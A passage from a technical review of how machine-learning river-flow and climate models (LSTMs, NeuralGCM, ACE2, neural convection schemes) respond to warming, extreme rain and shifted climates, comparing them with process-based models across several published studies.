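Squaring the errors gives large floods most of the weight. Missing one flood by 10 mm adds 100 to the upper sum, while an error of 0.1 mm on every day of a year, caused by modelling the effect of temperature wrongly, adds only 365 × 0.01 = 3.65. Kirchner proposes extracting the relationship between rain and flow from both the measurements and the model, and comparing the two. This tests the model more thoroughly than a score does, but it still depends on measurements, so it cannot cover a climate that has not yet occurred.

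### More runoff from California's mountains

Wi and Steinschneider tested the response to warming itself in an experiment published in 2022. They trained an LSTM on 15 catchments that drain into California's Central Valley and built three process-based models for comparison. The LSTM predicted later years best, with an average Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency of 0.86, against 0.79 for the best of the other three. They then warmed the weather record by 1, 2, 3 and 4 °C, left precipitation unchanged and calculated the runoff ratio R, which is total flow divided by total precipitation. The total should not rise, even in this snowy region:

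R₀ ≥ R₁ ≥ R₂ ≥ R₃ ≥ R₄,

where the subscript is the warming in degrees.

The process-based models met this condition in all 15 catchments, but the LSTM violated it in six. For the Feather River, the process-based models predicted that annual flow would fall by about 16 to 26 mm per degree, while the LSTM predicted a slight gain at every level of warming. The LSTM's seasonal pattern looked right, with more flow in winter and less in summer, so a test of timing alone would have missed the problem. A stricter held-out test also showed little sign of the problem, as the LSTM's average efficiency was still 0.79 when Wi and Steinschneider retrained it on the 15 coldest years and scored it on the ten warmest.

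Warming could conceivably increase total flow in a snowy catchment. If the snow melts earlier, more water runs off in the cold season, when little evaporates, and less remains to evaporate in summer. Wi and Steinschneider judged this explanation highly unlikely, because several studies of measured flow in the United States have linked warming to a smaller share of precipitation reaching the rivers. Melting glaciers could not explain the result, since permanent snow and ice cover at most 0.12% of any of the 15 catchments. The case against the snowmelt explanation still rests on regional evidence, so a slight predicted rise in one snowy catchment is weak evidence against a model, and catchments without snow allow a clearer test.

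### Four lowland catchments

Reichert and colleagues trained one LSTM on all 671 catchments in their American data set and calibrated two conceptual models, GR4neige and HBV, for each catchment separately. They chose 12 catchments for the test, including four warm, low-lying ones with little snow. In these 12, every model had an efficiency between 0.82 and 0.92 in the 15 years used for fitting and between 0.67 and 0.91 in the following 15 years. Poor fit therefore cannot explain a wrong response in these catchments.

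Three of the four possible outcomes of their test occurred when they added 10% to the rain or 1 °C to the temperature.

| Outcome | Where it occurred |
|---|---|
| Pass, models agree | Low catchments with more rain: all three models raised the flow by similar amounts |
| Pass, models disagree | Intermediate and high catchments, with either change: the signs were as expected but the sizes differed |
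| Fail, models disagree | Low catchments with warmer air: the conceptual models lowered the flow, and the LSTM often raised it |
| Fail, models agree | Nowhere |

In the high catchments, the LSTM's responses were smaller and smoother than those of the conceptual models. When the air warmed, the LSTM's extra spring flow began later and the shortage that followed ended earlier. Nobody knows the true size of these responses, so the researchers could not say which model was closer to reality. However, the result shows that models with similarly good fits can predict considerably different effects of warming.

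The LSTM failed more seriously in the lowlands. It often predicted more flow in warmer air, particularly during floods, in all four catchments and in different years. The conceptual models predicted less flow almost throughout, with brief increases where a flood peak shifted in time.

Reichert and colleagues did not immediately conclude that the LSTM was wrong. The conceptual models are built on much the same knowledge as the experts' expectation, so both could be wrong in the same way. The LSTM had also learned from hundreds of catchments in different climates, so it might have learned differences in vegetation and soil in warmer places that the conceptual models ignore.

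Joel Harms, one of the paper's two referees, asked for a better justification of this choice of models and found the guidance on how to carry out the method too broad. In response, Reichert and colleagues explained what strengths and weaknesses they expected of each type. This explanation clarifies why they compared the two types, but it does not cover how many models a tester needs or how different they should be.

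### Retraining on lower and lower catchments

To test whether the LSTM's predictions reflected a real effect, Reichert and colleagues retrained it in several ways and repeated the warming test in the four lowland catchments. They trained one version on all 671 catchments but with fewer catchment attributes. They trained the others only on catchments below a certain mean altitude, using five random seeds for each.

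| Training catchments | Mean altitude | Response of lowland flow to warming | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 671 | All | Mostly a rise | Fail |
| 671, fewer attributes | All | Wrong sign remains | Fail |
| 515 | Below 1,000 m | Mostly a rise | Fail |
| 361 | Below 500 m | Closer to the conceptual models | Fail |
| 211 | Below 300 m | Mostly a fall | Pass |

All the versions fitted the measured flow very well and responded almost identically to extra rain, but their responses to warming differed. The distance between these warming responses and those of the conceptual models, counting only disagreements in sign, shrank with each step down the table.

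This is strong evidence of a fault in the LSTM, even if the experts are wrong. Warmer air cannot both raise and lower the flow of the same river on the same day, so if two equally accurate versions of a network predict opposite signs, at least one must be wrong. The expected response is needed only to decide which. Because the version trained on the lowest catchments agreed with both the experts and the conceptual models, Reichert and colleagues considered a fault in the training more plausible than an error by the experts.

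An unlucky training run could also have produced a wrong sign. Training a neural network means searching for weights that minimise the error, and the search can end in a poor local minimum, where every small adjustment increases the error although better weights exist elsewhere. Harms suggested avoiding this with a loss function (the measure of error that training minimises) that is guaranteed to be convex and so has no poor local minima. Reichert and colleagues correctly replied that the many minima come from the structure of the LSTM and not from the loss function. The squared error is already convex in the predictions, but it is not convex in the weights, because the predictions depend on the weights in a complicated way. Changing the seed is a reasonable way to sample different minima. The versions trained on 515 catchments mostly predicted higher flow and those trained on 211 mostly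 predicted lower flow, so the choice of catchments apparently mattered more than the seed.

A referee asked how much performance the model would lose if the training data were restricted further. In one of the lowland catchments, reducing the training set from 211 catchments to 99 lowered the efficiency in the later years from 0.86 to 0.30. The network therefore needs many catchments, but training on unsuitable ones can make its response to warming wrong. The same referee proposed training on all the catchments first and then continuing with only the low-elevation ones, which might combine a good fit with a correct response. Reichert and colleagues did not try this because they wanted to examine the standard way of training an LSTM, but their published paper mentions it as a possibility.

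The sign reversal is harder to interpret than it appears in the table. The LSTM still failed after the researchers removed the 156 catchments above 1,000 m and then another 154 between 500 and 1,000 m. It passed only after they also removed the 150 catchments between 300 and 500 m, few of which are mountainous. Altitude is only a rough guide to snow, because a low catchment in the northern United States can have a long, snowy winter. Sorting the catchments by the share of precipitation that falls as snow would test more directly whether snowy catchments cause the error.

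The training set also shrank at every step. Separating the effects of its size and composition would require training another LSTM on 211 catchments drawn at random from all altitudes. The study included no such model.

### Too much water lost around the Great Lakes

In their 2024 study of the Great Lakes region, Wi and Steinschneider found an error in the opposite direction. With 4 °C of warming, their three conceptual models correctly predicted a smaller loss of water with Priestley–Taylor PET (6% to 9%) than with the exaggerated Hamon values (17% to 25%).

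The LSTM's predicted flow fell by about 20% with Priestley–Taylor and by almost the same amount with Hamon. The direction was right, but the fall with Priestley–Taylor was two to three times that of the conceptual models. Even so, in 71 catchments excluded from its training, the LSTM predicted measured flow much better than conceptual models whose settings came from nearby catchments.

Wi and Steinschneider attribute the excessive loss to the historical correlation between temperature and PET. In their records, the daily correlation averaged 0.94 for the Hamon formula and 0.83 for Priestley–Taylor. A network trained on such data can predict evaporation from temperature almost as well as from PET, and nothing in the training forces it to use PET. This affects its predictions only when the two inputs no longer rise and fall together. With 4 °C of warming and unchanged sunshine, Priestley–Taylor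 PET rises moderately, but a network that relies on temperature predicts evaporation as if sunshine had also increased, as it usually does in warmer weather.

They first suspected that the LSTM had been trained on too narrow a range of climates, so they tested the same warming on a national LSTM, which other researchers had trained on 531 catchments across the United States, many of them much warmer. This network does not receive PET, but it receives temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure (a measure of humidity), from which PET can be calculated. In 29 catchments around the Great Lakes, its median loss was about 25%, even larger than that of the regional LSTM.

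A comparison of real catchments suggests where this figure comes from. Wi and Steinschneider took every pair from the 531 catchments whose average precipitation differed by no more than 1%. They then compared how flow, PET and radiation differed when one catchment in a pair was 4 °C warmer than the other with the calculated effect of warming a single catchment by 4 °C.

| | Warmer catchment of a pair | Same catchment after warming |
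|---|---|---|
| Solar radiation | About 9% more | Unchanged |
| PET (Priestley–Taylor) | About 20% more | 9% to 14% more |
| Flow | About 20% less | Should fall by less than 20% |

Warmer places are also sunnier, so they lose more water than warmth alone would explain. The national LSTM seems to have learned this pattern across places and applied it to warming over time. Daily temperature and radiation are also correlated within each catchment, with a median correlation of 0.85, so the daily record gives the network little information for separating their effects.

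The failure seems to be a systematic mistake more than erratic behaviour on strange inputs, because the loss predicted by the national LSTM is close to the 20% difference between real catchments. Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that an unnatural combination of inputs could explain the failure, since they left most of the weather unchanged. But a network with the right causal structure would handle the shift, and one of their variants with built-in physical constraints did respond much like the conceptual models.

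The right size for the loss is less certain. No measurements exist for these rivers in a climate 4 °C warmer, and the range of 6% to 9% depends on the conceptual models and the Priestley–Taylor formula. The evidence against the LSTM does not depend on that range, because two very different estimates of PET led to almost the same loss.

### Short warm spells

Learned models can respond wrongly to temperature in ordinary weather, as well as to unusual inputs such as a permanently warmer climate. Bayati, Ameli and Razavi (2026), in *Interrogating the Functional Realism of Deep Learning Rainfall–Runoff Models*, examined an LSTM in 672 North American catchments where it predicted flow well. For each catchment, they estimated impulse response functions, which describe how the simulated flow changes over time after an isolated pulse of precipitation, temperature or PET.

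In over 70% of the rain-dominated catchments, simulated flow rose with short increases in temperature, even when no rain fell. The simulated river also reacted faster. In snow-dominated catchments, the LSTM frequently treated PET as a cause of flow from melting snow. PET is high on warm, sunny days, when snow melts quickly, but it does not cause the melting.

The LSTM received PET as a separate input, so the effect of warmth on evaporation should reach the flow mainly through PET. Where there is no snow, a pulse of temperature alone should therefore have little effect on the flow. Unlike in the other tests, the lack of a decrease is not an error here, but a clear increase is.

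Bayati and colleagues suggest several possible causes. The seasons can create misleading correlations between temperature and flow. The inputs may lack an important driver, so the network uses temperature in its place. Networks also tend to learn simple patterns that work well enough. The training data may also mix catchments that work in different ways. In a snowy catchment, a warm spell melts snow and raises the river within days, and a network trained on both snowy and rainy catchments could apply this pattern to places where it rains all winter. Such mixing would also fit the results of Reichert and colleagues, but neither study has shown that it is the cause.

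### Why the errors differ

The studies disagree about the direction of the error, and they also differ in nearly every part of their design.

| Test | Warming | Other inputs changed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wi and Steinschneider, California | 1 to 4 °C, permanent | None | Total flow rose in 6 of 15 catchments |
| Reichert and colleagues, lowlands | 1 °C, permanent | None | Flow often rose, especially in floods |
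| Wi and Steinschneider, Great Lakes | 4 °C, permanent | PET | Average flow fell by about 20% |
| Wi and Steinschneider, national LSTM | 4 °C, permanent | Vapour pressure | Average flow fell by about 25% |
| Bayati and colleagues | Short pulse | None | Flow rose in over 70% of rain-dominated catchments |

Time scale could reconcile some of these results. Let g(k) be the change in simulated flow k days after a single day that is 1 °C warmer. If the effects of successive days simply add up, permanent warming by 1 °C changes the flow by

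g(0) + g(1) + g(2) + …

In a hypothetical model, one warm day raises the predicted flow by 0.02 mm on each of the first five days and lowers it by 0.001 mm on each of the next 200. This model would predict higher flow after a warm spell, as the LSTM of Bayati and colleagues did, but lower flow in a warmer climate, where the effects add up to 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 mm per day. An LSTM does not simply add effects like this, but the example shows that the two findings need not conflict.

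Time scale does not explain why the predicted lowland flows rose in the test by Reichert and colleagues. They warmed the entire record, as Wi and Steinschneider did, and the LSTM predicted higher flows most of the time, so its annual total probably would have risen as well.

The same network can err in opposite directions depending on which inputs the tester updates. The Great Lakes LSTM lost too much water when Wi and Steinschneider updated only the daily inputs. When they also updated the catchment attributes that depend on climate, such as average temperature, aridity and the share of snow, their three Great Lakes networks predicted more flow in 15% to 40% of the catchments, depending on the network and the PET formula. The standard LSTM did so most often. Reporting only one of these two runs would give a misleading account of the network.

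But the choice of inputs cannot fully explain these errors. The California LSTM had no climate attributes that could have been out of date, and it still raised its predicted flow. Supplying PET did not prevent the excessive losses around the Great Lakes, and the national LSTM showed the same error without PET.

The location of the catchments matters. In the 2022 experiment, Wi and Steinschneider had already run the national LSTM with up to 4 °C of warming in all 531 catchments. Total flow rose in 27 of them, all in the western United States. Around the Great Lakes it fell, as it should, but the 2024 study found that it fell too far. The same network made opposite errors in different regions, with the same inputs and over the same kind of period. A test that checked only the sign of the change would have passed the Great Lakes catchments.

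It remains unclear why the LSTM of Reichert and colleagues predicted higher flow in lowland catchments when the national LSTM rarely did so outside the mountains. Both models were trained on catchments from the same American data set. But Wi and Steinschneider raised the vapour pressure along with the temperature and averaged the predictions of ten trained networks, and either step may have contributed to the difference. Running both tests on both models in the same catchments would narrow down the cause.

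### Do more varied catchments help?

Wi and Steinschneider concluded in 2022 that training on a large and varied set of catchments probably makes projections more reliable. They reasoned that a network can learn from warm catchments how cooler ones will behave after warming. The results seemed to support this, since predicted total flow rose in 40% of catchments with the California LSTM and in only 5% with the national one.

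However, these percentages come from different sets of catchments. The California catchments are all in a snowy part of the West, and the national LSTM failed only in the West, mostly in snowy mountains. Its overall failure rate is low in large part because the national set includes many eastern catchments. Five catchments in the national set lie inside the larger California ones, which allows a rough comparison. The national LSTM predicted that warming would increase total flow for some of these five and decrease it for others, with no clear relation to the California LSTM's predictions.

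Some of the 27 rises may also be correct. Nine of those catchments have more than 1% of their area under permanent snow or ice, and melting ice can raise a river's flow for a time, which would count in favour of the national LSTM. But a few of the catchments in southern California and Arizona have little or no snow, and Wi and Steinschneider could not think of any mechanism that would increase the flow there.

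Scott Steinschneider raised this earlier work in the public discussion of the paper by Reichert and colleagues in July 2023. He asked them to explain what their study added and to compare its results with his own. He considered the changes in precipitation, the separate treatment of altitude classes, and the retraining to be new. Reichert and colleagues agreed and revised the paper. In the published version, they describe more varied training data as one of two ways forward, but report that it failed for their lowland catchments, where adding higher ones made the response worse. They considered combining machine learning with conceptual models more promising, at least for systems whose mechanisms are well understood.

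The two positions are closer than they look, because the argument for variety depends on the direction of the expected change. A cool catchment will become more like today's warmer ones, so a network trained on warmer catchments has relevant examples. For a warm lowland catchment, the relevant examples come from even warmer catchments. Cold highland catchments provide no information about that future, and they add many cases in which warmth raises the flow by melting snow. Reichert and colleagues accept that additional data help when they are relevant, and the poor fit with only 99 catchments confirms this.

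Around the Great Lakes, the national LSTM, trained on more varied catchments, came closer than the regional networks to the conceptual models' predicted changes in the seasonal timing of flow. It also remained stable when Wi and Steinschneider updated the catchment attributes. But it still predicted too much water loss, because warm catchments are usually sunny across the whole country, and adding more of them doesn't remove that correlation. To learn the effect of warming alone, a network would need examples of catchments that are warmer without being sunnier.

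## Weak or flat responses: extreme rain and warmer climates

A model can respond in the right direction but far too weakly. Tests of learned river and climate models have found this under both extreme rain and strong warming.

### A flood-forecasting LSTM on an invented catchment

The LSTM that passed 5 of 11 HydroTuring tests comes from the same line of models as a system that forecasts extreme floods worldwide, even on rivers without gauges. Li and colleagues ran the LSTM with its publicly released weights. HydroTuring does not supply all the inputs the LSTM needs, so the adapter derived net radiation and surface pressure from the generated weather. It took the catchment attributes from the first year of that weather or from the average of the training catchments. The operational forecasting system might therefore behave differently.

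The model failed six tests.

| Change | Result | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Largest storm scaled up to ten times | 35 of 526 mm of added rain ran off (7%) | At least 10% |
| Two years without rain | Almost constant flow of 0.3 mm per day, with a coefficient of variation of 0.02 | At least 0.1 |
| Air 3 °C warmer or cooler | Right sign on all five seeds, but too small a response on three | At least 0.1 of the change in PET |
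| Snow falls as rain instead | Runoff changed by 8.4% of the rain | At most 5% |
| Storm of 120 mm added | Later runoff fell 0.18 mm per day below the original run | No reduction |
| Same month in hourly and daily steps | Runoff differed by 73.8% of the rain | At most 10% |

A test that checked only the direction of the model's response would have passed it on extreme rain, the dry years and warming. Even if the catchment's soil had been completely dry, it could have held only 320 mm of the 526 mm of added rain, and almost all of the remaining 200 mm or so would have had to reach the river. In another test, 32% of the added rain ran off, so the LSTM does not underestimate runoff in every storm. The much smaller share under extreme rain suggests that its response flattens.

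The rule for the dry years is that runoff may only decline. A constant flow satisfies a weak version of this rule because it never rises. The model failed only because HydroTuring also requires the flow to vary. Li and colleagues attribute the constant flow to a minimum that the network learned from its training catchments. Groundwater can keep a real river flowing for a long time, but a constant 0.3 mm per day adds up to about 220 mm over two years, and the store that supplies this water should gradually run down.

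The model narrowly failed the warming test. On the seed that Li and colleagues report in detail, runoff fell by 0.088 times the increase in PET. The model would have passed with a limit of 0.08, although its response was less than half that of the exact model, 0.20.

The failure with hourly data probably has little to do with hydrology. The network has no input for the length of a time step, so it processes each hourly rainfall rate as if it were a day's rain.

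The model passed the other five tests:

- An added storm changed nothing before the day it fell.
- After three years of constant weather with 2.5 mm of rain per day, the flow had settled at 0.63 mm per day.
- Over ten years, 34% of the rain became runoff, within the physical limits of 12% and 105%.
- A 60 mm storm produced 16.4 mm more runoff on a wet catchment than on a dry one. The test requires at least 1.2 mm.
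- Changing the area of the catchment left the depth of runoff unchanged.

Li and colleagues conclude that the model passes where the answer follows from its structure or from a plausible average response, and fails wherever the test moves the input outside the training regime. The first part is convincing for the added storm, because an LSTM processes the record in order and cannot respond to rain that has not yet fallen. The second part is less clear-cut, because the model passed the test with three years of constant weather, which no real catchment has either. Li and colleagues plan a version with the attributes of real catchments, which should make such results easier to interpret.

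### Design storms in Switzerland

Baste and colleagues tested extreme rain on real catchments using design rainfall, which engineers use to plan dams and drains. It is an estimate of the heaviest rain expected on average once in a given number of years, such as 50 or 300. They took these estimates for 25 Swiss catchments with a weather station nearby and found 201 very wet days in the record, with 34 to 139 mm of rain. They replaced the rain on those days with design storms lasting one, three or five days. For comparison, they ran the same storms through a hybrid model, in which an LSTM sets the parameters of a conceptual model.

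Hydrologists usually expect the share of rain that reaches the river to rise in larger storms, or at least not to fall, because more of the ground becomes saturated. If Q(P) is the peak flow after a storm with rainfall P, this gives the relation

Q(P₂) / P₂ ≥ Q(P₁) / P₁ for P₂ > P₁.

The flow has to rise by at least the same percentage as the rain. The tester can check this without knowing the true flow. The table shows the changes when the return period of a one-day storm increases from 50 to 300 years.

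| Events | Rain | LSTM flow | Hybrid flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three catchments with the highest flows | +39% | +6% | +51% |
| Highest-flow event in each of the 25 catchments | +43% | +25% | +48% |

The LSTM passes a sign test in both rows but breaks the relation. In the three catchments with the highest flows, its predicted flow per millimetre of rain falls by about 24% (1.06/1.39 = 0.76). The hybrid model satisfies the relation, but this is weak evidence that its flows are right, because its conceptual part is designed to respond almost linearly to rain, which made a pass almost certain. Baste and colleagues also acknowledge that a real catchment can sometimes respond less than proportionally.

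The fixed ceiling on an LSTM's output explains only part of this. An LSTM updates each memory value c once a day:

c(today) = f · c(yesterday) + i · g.

The candidate g contains the new information, the input gate i controls how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate f controls how much of the old value remains. Both gates take values between 0 and 1. Baste and colleagues found that most one-day design storms never reached the memory, because the input gate filtered them out or the forget gate discarded most of the earlier information. The number of memory values near their limit hardly changed as the storms grew, and even 1,000 mm of rain in one day did not bring all of them close to it. Three-day storms brought more of them close to the limit.

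Larger networks and more data helped somewhat. The highest predicted flow in the design storms rose from 60 to 75 mm per day with four times as many hidden values, and to 110 mm when the training data also included American catchments. Baste and colleagues also changed the training objective to give the largest errors more weight. This raised the ceiling to about 101 mm but did not raise the flows the network predicted, and it made the network less accurate overall.

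With the measured rain on the same 201 days, the LSTM was more accurate than the hybrid model, with a typical error of 1.08 mm per day against 1.22. Its response did not flatten markedly in catchments where little rain becomes runoff. The gap between the two models was smaller for three-day storms than for one-day storms, and smallest for five-day storms.

Researchers can also test unseen extremes by leaving the largest floods out of the training data and scoring the model on them. Baste and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Frame and colleagues that did this with American catchments. On the most extreme events, an LSTM did better than one conceptual model and only slightly worse than another. In a later study with the same design, the LSTM performed well overall, but its predictions lacked the highest flows. Because the excluded floods were measured, such tests can show how large the model's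 error is. However, they put the model at a disadvantage by excluding floods that any developer would train on, and they cannot test floods larger than the largest on record.

### Warming the sea under a simulated atmosphere

Many atmosphere models take sea surface temperature as an input. In the standard warming test, researchers raise it by the same amount everywhere, often 4 °C, and run the model for several years. They then subtract the results of a run with the original temperatures to get the model's response to warming. No observations exist for such a world, so they compare this response with that of physics-based climate models.

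Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) used seven physics-based models for this comparison in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model*. For each degree of sea warming, the air near the surface warmed by 1.05 °C on average and global rainfall rose by 3.4%. High above the tropics, the air warmed about twice as much as the sea, because warmer air carries more water vapour upwards and releases more heat when the vapour condenses. The jet streams shifted towards the poles by 0.38 degrees of latitude.

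They tested NeuralGCM, which calculates the large-scale motion of the air with conventional equations and uses a neural network for other processes, such as clouds. The version they used was trained on weather data from 2001 to 2018. They regard 3 °C and 4 °C of warming as outside the training range because sea temperatures rarely vary by more than 2 °C from year to year. They ran three 36-year simulations at each of two levels of warming and 20 one-year simulations at each of four levels.

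| Model and warming | Air near the surface (°C per °C) | Rain (% per °C) |
|---|---|---|
| Physics-based models, +4 °C | 1.05 | 3.4 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +2 °C | 0.97 | 4.2 |
| NeuralGCM, 36 years, +4 °C | 0.75 | 4.1 |
| NeuralGCM, 1 year, +1 °C | 1.01 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, 1 year, +2 °C | 0.94 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, 1 year, +3 °C | 0.89 | 3.8 |
| NeuralGCM, 1 year, +4 °C | 0.89 | 3.7 |

The signs are all correct, and the rainfall response is close to that of the physics-based models and almost proportional to the warming. The temperature response in the long runs flattens more than the per-degree averages show. The air warms by 2 × 0.97 = 1.94 °C with 2 °C of sea warming and by 4 × 0.75 = 3.00 °C with 4 °C, so the last two degrees of sea warming add only 1.06 °C, or 0.53 °C per degree. In the one-year runs they add 0.84 °C per degree, so the response flattens much less.

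Chen, Leung and colleagues expected NeuralGCM to warm too little because it lacks the land-surface feedbacks that amplify warming. Their absence would weaken the response at both levels of warming, so it does not obviously explain why the response per degree is smaller at the higher level. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023), which introduced the model, had already reported a similar limit. NeuralGCM's simulations agreed broadly with a physics-based model at 1 °C and 2 °C of warming but became unrealistic at 4 °C.

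Global averages also hide errors in simulated winds. In the southern hemisphere, NeuralGCM's jet stream moved 0.64 degrees of latitude towards the equator per degree of warming, while in the physics-based models it moved towards the pole. In the northern hemisphere, NeuralGCM's jet stream moved in the right direction, but the shift was not statistically significant.

Higher up, around where the troposphere meets the stratosphere, NeuralGCM cooled the tropical air too much. Historically, the surface has warmed while the lower stratosphere has cooled, mainly because carbon dioxide has increased and ozone has declined. NeuralGCM receives neither gas as an input. Chen, Leung and colleagues think it learned to associate a warm sea with a cold stratosphere, much as river models can use temperature as a stand-in for sunshine. When only the sea warms, this association produces cooling that has no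 physical cause.

### The right climate at the wrong time

ACE2, the second version of the ACE emulator, simulates the whole atmosphere with a neural network. It predicts the weather six hours ahead, uses that prediction as the next starting point, and can run this way for decades. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) ran it from 1940 to 2020 with the observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide. It followed global warming closely, with an R² of 0.93 for annual air temperature. For comparison, two runs of a physics-based model with the same sea temperatures agree with each other with an R² of 0.97. ACE2 was about as accurate in a decade held out from training. It also reproduced how rainfall patterns shift during El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific.

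This is a demanding test of stability but a weaker test of the response to warming, because the prescribed sea temperatures supply much of the trend. Carbon dioxide and sea temperature also rose together over that period, so the run could not expose ACE's problem when one changes without the other. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* reports that one version of ACE2 cooled the land when the sea warmed uniformly. A global average might not reveal this cooling, because air over the ocean stays close to the temperature of the water.

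The same paper describes an error of timing in a version of ACE2 connected to a simple model of the upper ocean. The emulator was trained on climates that had fully adjusted to one, two or four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. It accurately reproduced the climate at three times that level, which was not in its training data, and did reasonably well when carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year. But when the researchers quadrupled carbon dioxide abruptly, the emulator failed to conserve energy, and its atmosphere jumped almost immediately to its final state although the ocean had hardly begun to warm.

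This emulator would pass a directional test that compares only the climates before and long after the change, so the tester also has to check the years in between. The newer version of the emulator, trained with independent changes in the two inputs, was accurate both under uniform sea warming and after an abrupt quadrupling. The researchers could judge the size and timing of the response as well as its sign because they could run the physics-based model that the emulator imitates under the same conditions.

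*Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) also reports that learned emulators can predict fast changes in the global water cycle, such as the immediate response to carbon dioxide. Within days, extra carbon dioxide slows the atmosphere's loss of heat. If the sea temperature stays the same, less heat from condensation is needed to balance the loss, so rainfall decreases. The researchers calculated the heating with a physics-based radiation program and fed it into ACE as it ran. They also designed a simpler test in which the tester can calculate the correct change in rainfall directly. The results do not show what would happen over decades, when the ocean itself warms.

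Warming one patch of sea at a time reveals more detail than uniform warming, because the atmosphere responds differently depending on where the sea warms. In *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025), ACE2 ran a standard set of these experiments about 100 times faster than the physics-based model and produced qualitatively similar changes in radiation at the top of the atmosphere. An earlier study found that the version of ACE2 trained on historical weather data also gave a reasonable map of these effects. However, that version probably underestimated how strongly the radiation responded to historical warming.

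### Measuring a response that is too weak

Past climates provide another way to measure this weakness. About 6,000 years ago, in the mid-Holocene, the Earth's orbit distributed sunlight differently over the seasons. *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) describes ocean emulators that learned from simulations of one climate and then received the winds, sunlight and other driving conditions of another. The researchers compared each emulator's response with the simulated one, using the amplitude ratio

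A = σ(emulator) / σ(simulation),

where σ is the standard deviation of the response across the map. If every local change has the right sign but half the right size, the two maps correlate perfectly, but A is 0.5.

The emulators captured the broad pattern and timing of the changes in the seasons but underestimated their size. When each emulator ran only in the climate it had learned from, the difference between the two climates was almost exactly right, with a correlation of 0.99 and an amplitude ratio of 1.03. The emulators could therefore represent both climates, and they underestimated the changes only when they had to move from one climate to the other.

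### A neural thunderstorm scheme in a warmer world

A climate model can also use a neural network for just one process. Its grid cells are too large for it to simulate individual thunderstorms, so a separate part of the model, the convection scheme, estimates how storms heat and dry the air. Germain, Balogh and colleagues (2025), in *Improvement of a neural network convection scheme by including triggering*, replaced most of this scheme with two networks. One predicts whether a storm is active in a given column of air, and the other calculates the heating and the change in moisture. The researchers trained both networks on one simulated year of the present climate.

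The researchers then raised the sea temperature by 4 °C and ran the model for five years. The simulation remained stable, which shows only that errors did not build up enough to make the model fail. The typical error in average rainfall, measured against the original convection scheme in the same climate, grew by half, from 0.651 mm per day in the present climate to 0.976 mm per day in the warmer one.

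One cause was that the networks took the absolute amount of water vapour as an input. Warm air can hold more vapour, so this amount often goes beyond the training range in a warmer climate. Relative humidity, the amount as a share of the maximum the air can hold, stays in a similar range. When Germain and colleagues retrained the networks with relative humidity, the error in the warmer climate fell to 0.845 mm per day. The error in the heat radiated to space also fell, from 4.98 to 3.72 watts per square metre, but predictions of reflected sunlight became less accurate.

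Networks trained in the warmer climate worked well there and remained fairly accurate in the present one, while those trained in the present climate lost more accuracy in the warmer one. Germain and colleagues link this to an earlier finding that air outside the tropics in a warmer world resembles tropical air today. A warmer world still has cold regions, so its data also cover much of the present range.

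### Winter and summer as substitutes for two climates

Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *No Epoch Like the Present*, criticise tests that warm the sea uniformly, because real oceans warm unevenly and because most studies examine three scenarios or fewer. They propose training a model on one season and testing it on another. The inputs differ between winter and summer, but the laws of physics are the same and correct answers exist for both.

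They measure how far apart two seasons are with the energy distance

2 · E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖,

where X and X′ are random states of the atmosphere from one season, Y and Y′ are random states from the other, and E denotes the average. The distance is zero only if the two seasons have the same distribution. To allow for the fact that some seasons are harder to predict, they divide the model's error by that of a model trained on the test season. If a winter-trained model has an error of 3 in summer and a summer-trained model has an error of 2, the ratio is 1.5.

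Stanley-Clamp and colleagues trained 336 networks that predict the effects of small-scale processes such as clouds and storms. The error ratio generally increased with the distance between the training and test seasons, in every region and for every type of network. Exceptions included cases where networks trained on a different season predicted a particular output better than networks trained on the test season.

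A test of whether seasons can stand in for climate change used up to 200 trained versions of a simpler network that predicts monthly rainfall. In three of four regions, the versions that did better when moving from the cool to the warm season also did better when moving from 1979–1988 to 2019–2025. The link was unreliable where the climate had changed little compared with the difference between the seasons.

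Seasonal tests need little computation and measure real errors, so they are useful for choosing between networks before running a warming simulation, which needs much more. But the climate shift in this comparison, over only about 40 years, is much smaller than 4 °C of sea warming, and no season on record has the conditions of a much warmer world. A network that generalises from winter to summer could still respond too weakly when the sea becomes warmer than in any summer so far.

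### Checking every input at once

A directional test usually changes one or two inputs. For a neural network, the tester can calculate the effect of a small change in every input at once, because the training software already computes such derivatives. If J is the output of interest and x₁, x₂, … are the inputs, the sensitivities are

Sᵢ = ∂J/∂xᵢ.

Small changes Δxᵢ in the inputs change the output by approximately S₁Δx₁ + S₂Δx₂ + …, so each sensitivity Sᵢ gives the sign and size of the response to a small change in xᵢ.

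In *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) compared the sensitivities learned by neural networks with the physical ones in a simulated layer of fluid heated from below. They trained four types of network on 50 simulations and tested them on 20 others. They obtained the correct sensitivities from an adjoint model, which works backwards through the physical equations to calculate how a later result depends on earlier conditions. Here, that result was the average temperature of a small region 20 steps ahead.

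All four networks forecast the fluid well, with average relative errors below about 12% even after 100 steps. Their sensitivities differed much more. The relative error of a set of sensitivities is the size of its difference from the correct set, divided by the size of the correct set. Cosine similarity compares only the patterns of the two sets and is 1 when they match.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of sensitivities | Cosine similarity |
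|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | About 0.6 | About 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | Close to 2 | About 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | About 1.4 | About 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | Close to 2 | About 0.3 |

A network that did not respond to its inputs would have a relative error of exactly 1. Three of the four networks had larger errors than this, although their positive cosine similarities show that they had learned part of the pattern. The second-best forecaster's sensitivities were no better than the worst forecaster's.

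Nonlinear effects do not explain the errors. Chen, Zhan and colleagues also changed the starting conditions by larger amounts and ran the networks forward. Each network's sensitivities predicted its own response well, but that response differed from the simulated fluid's. The ranking of the networks stayed the same.

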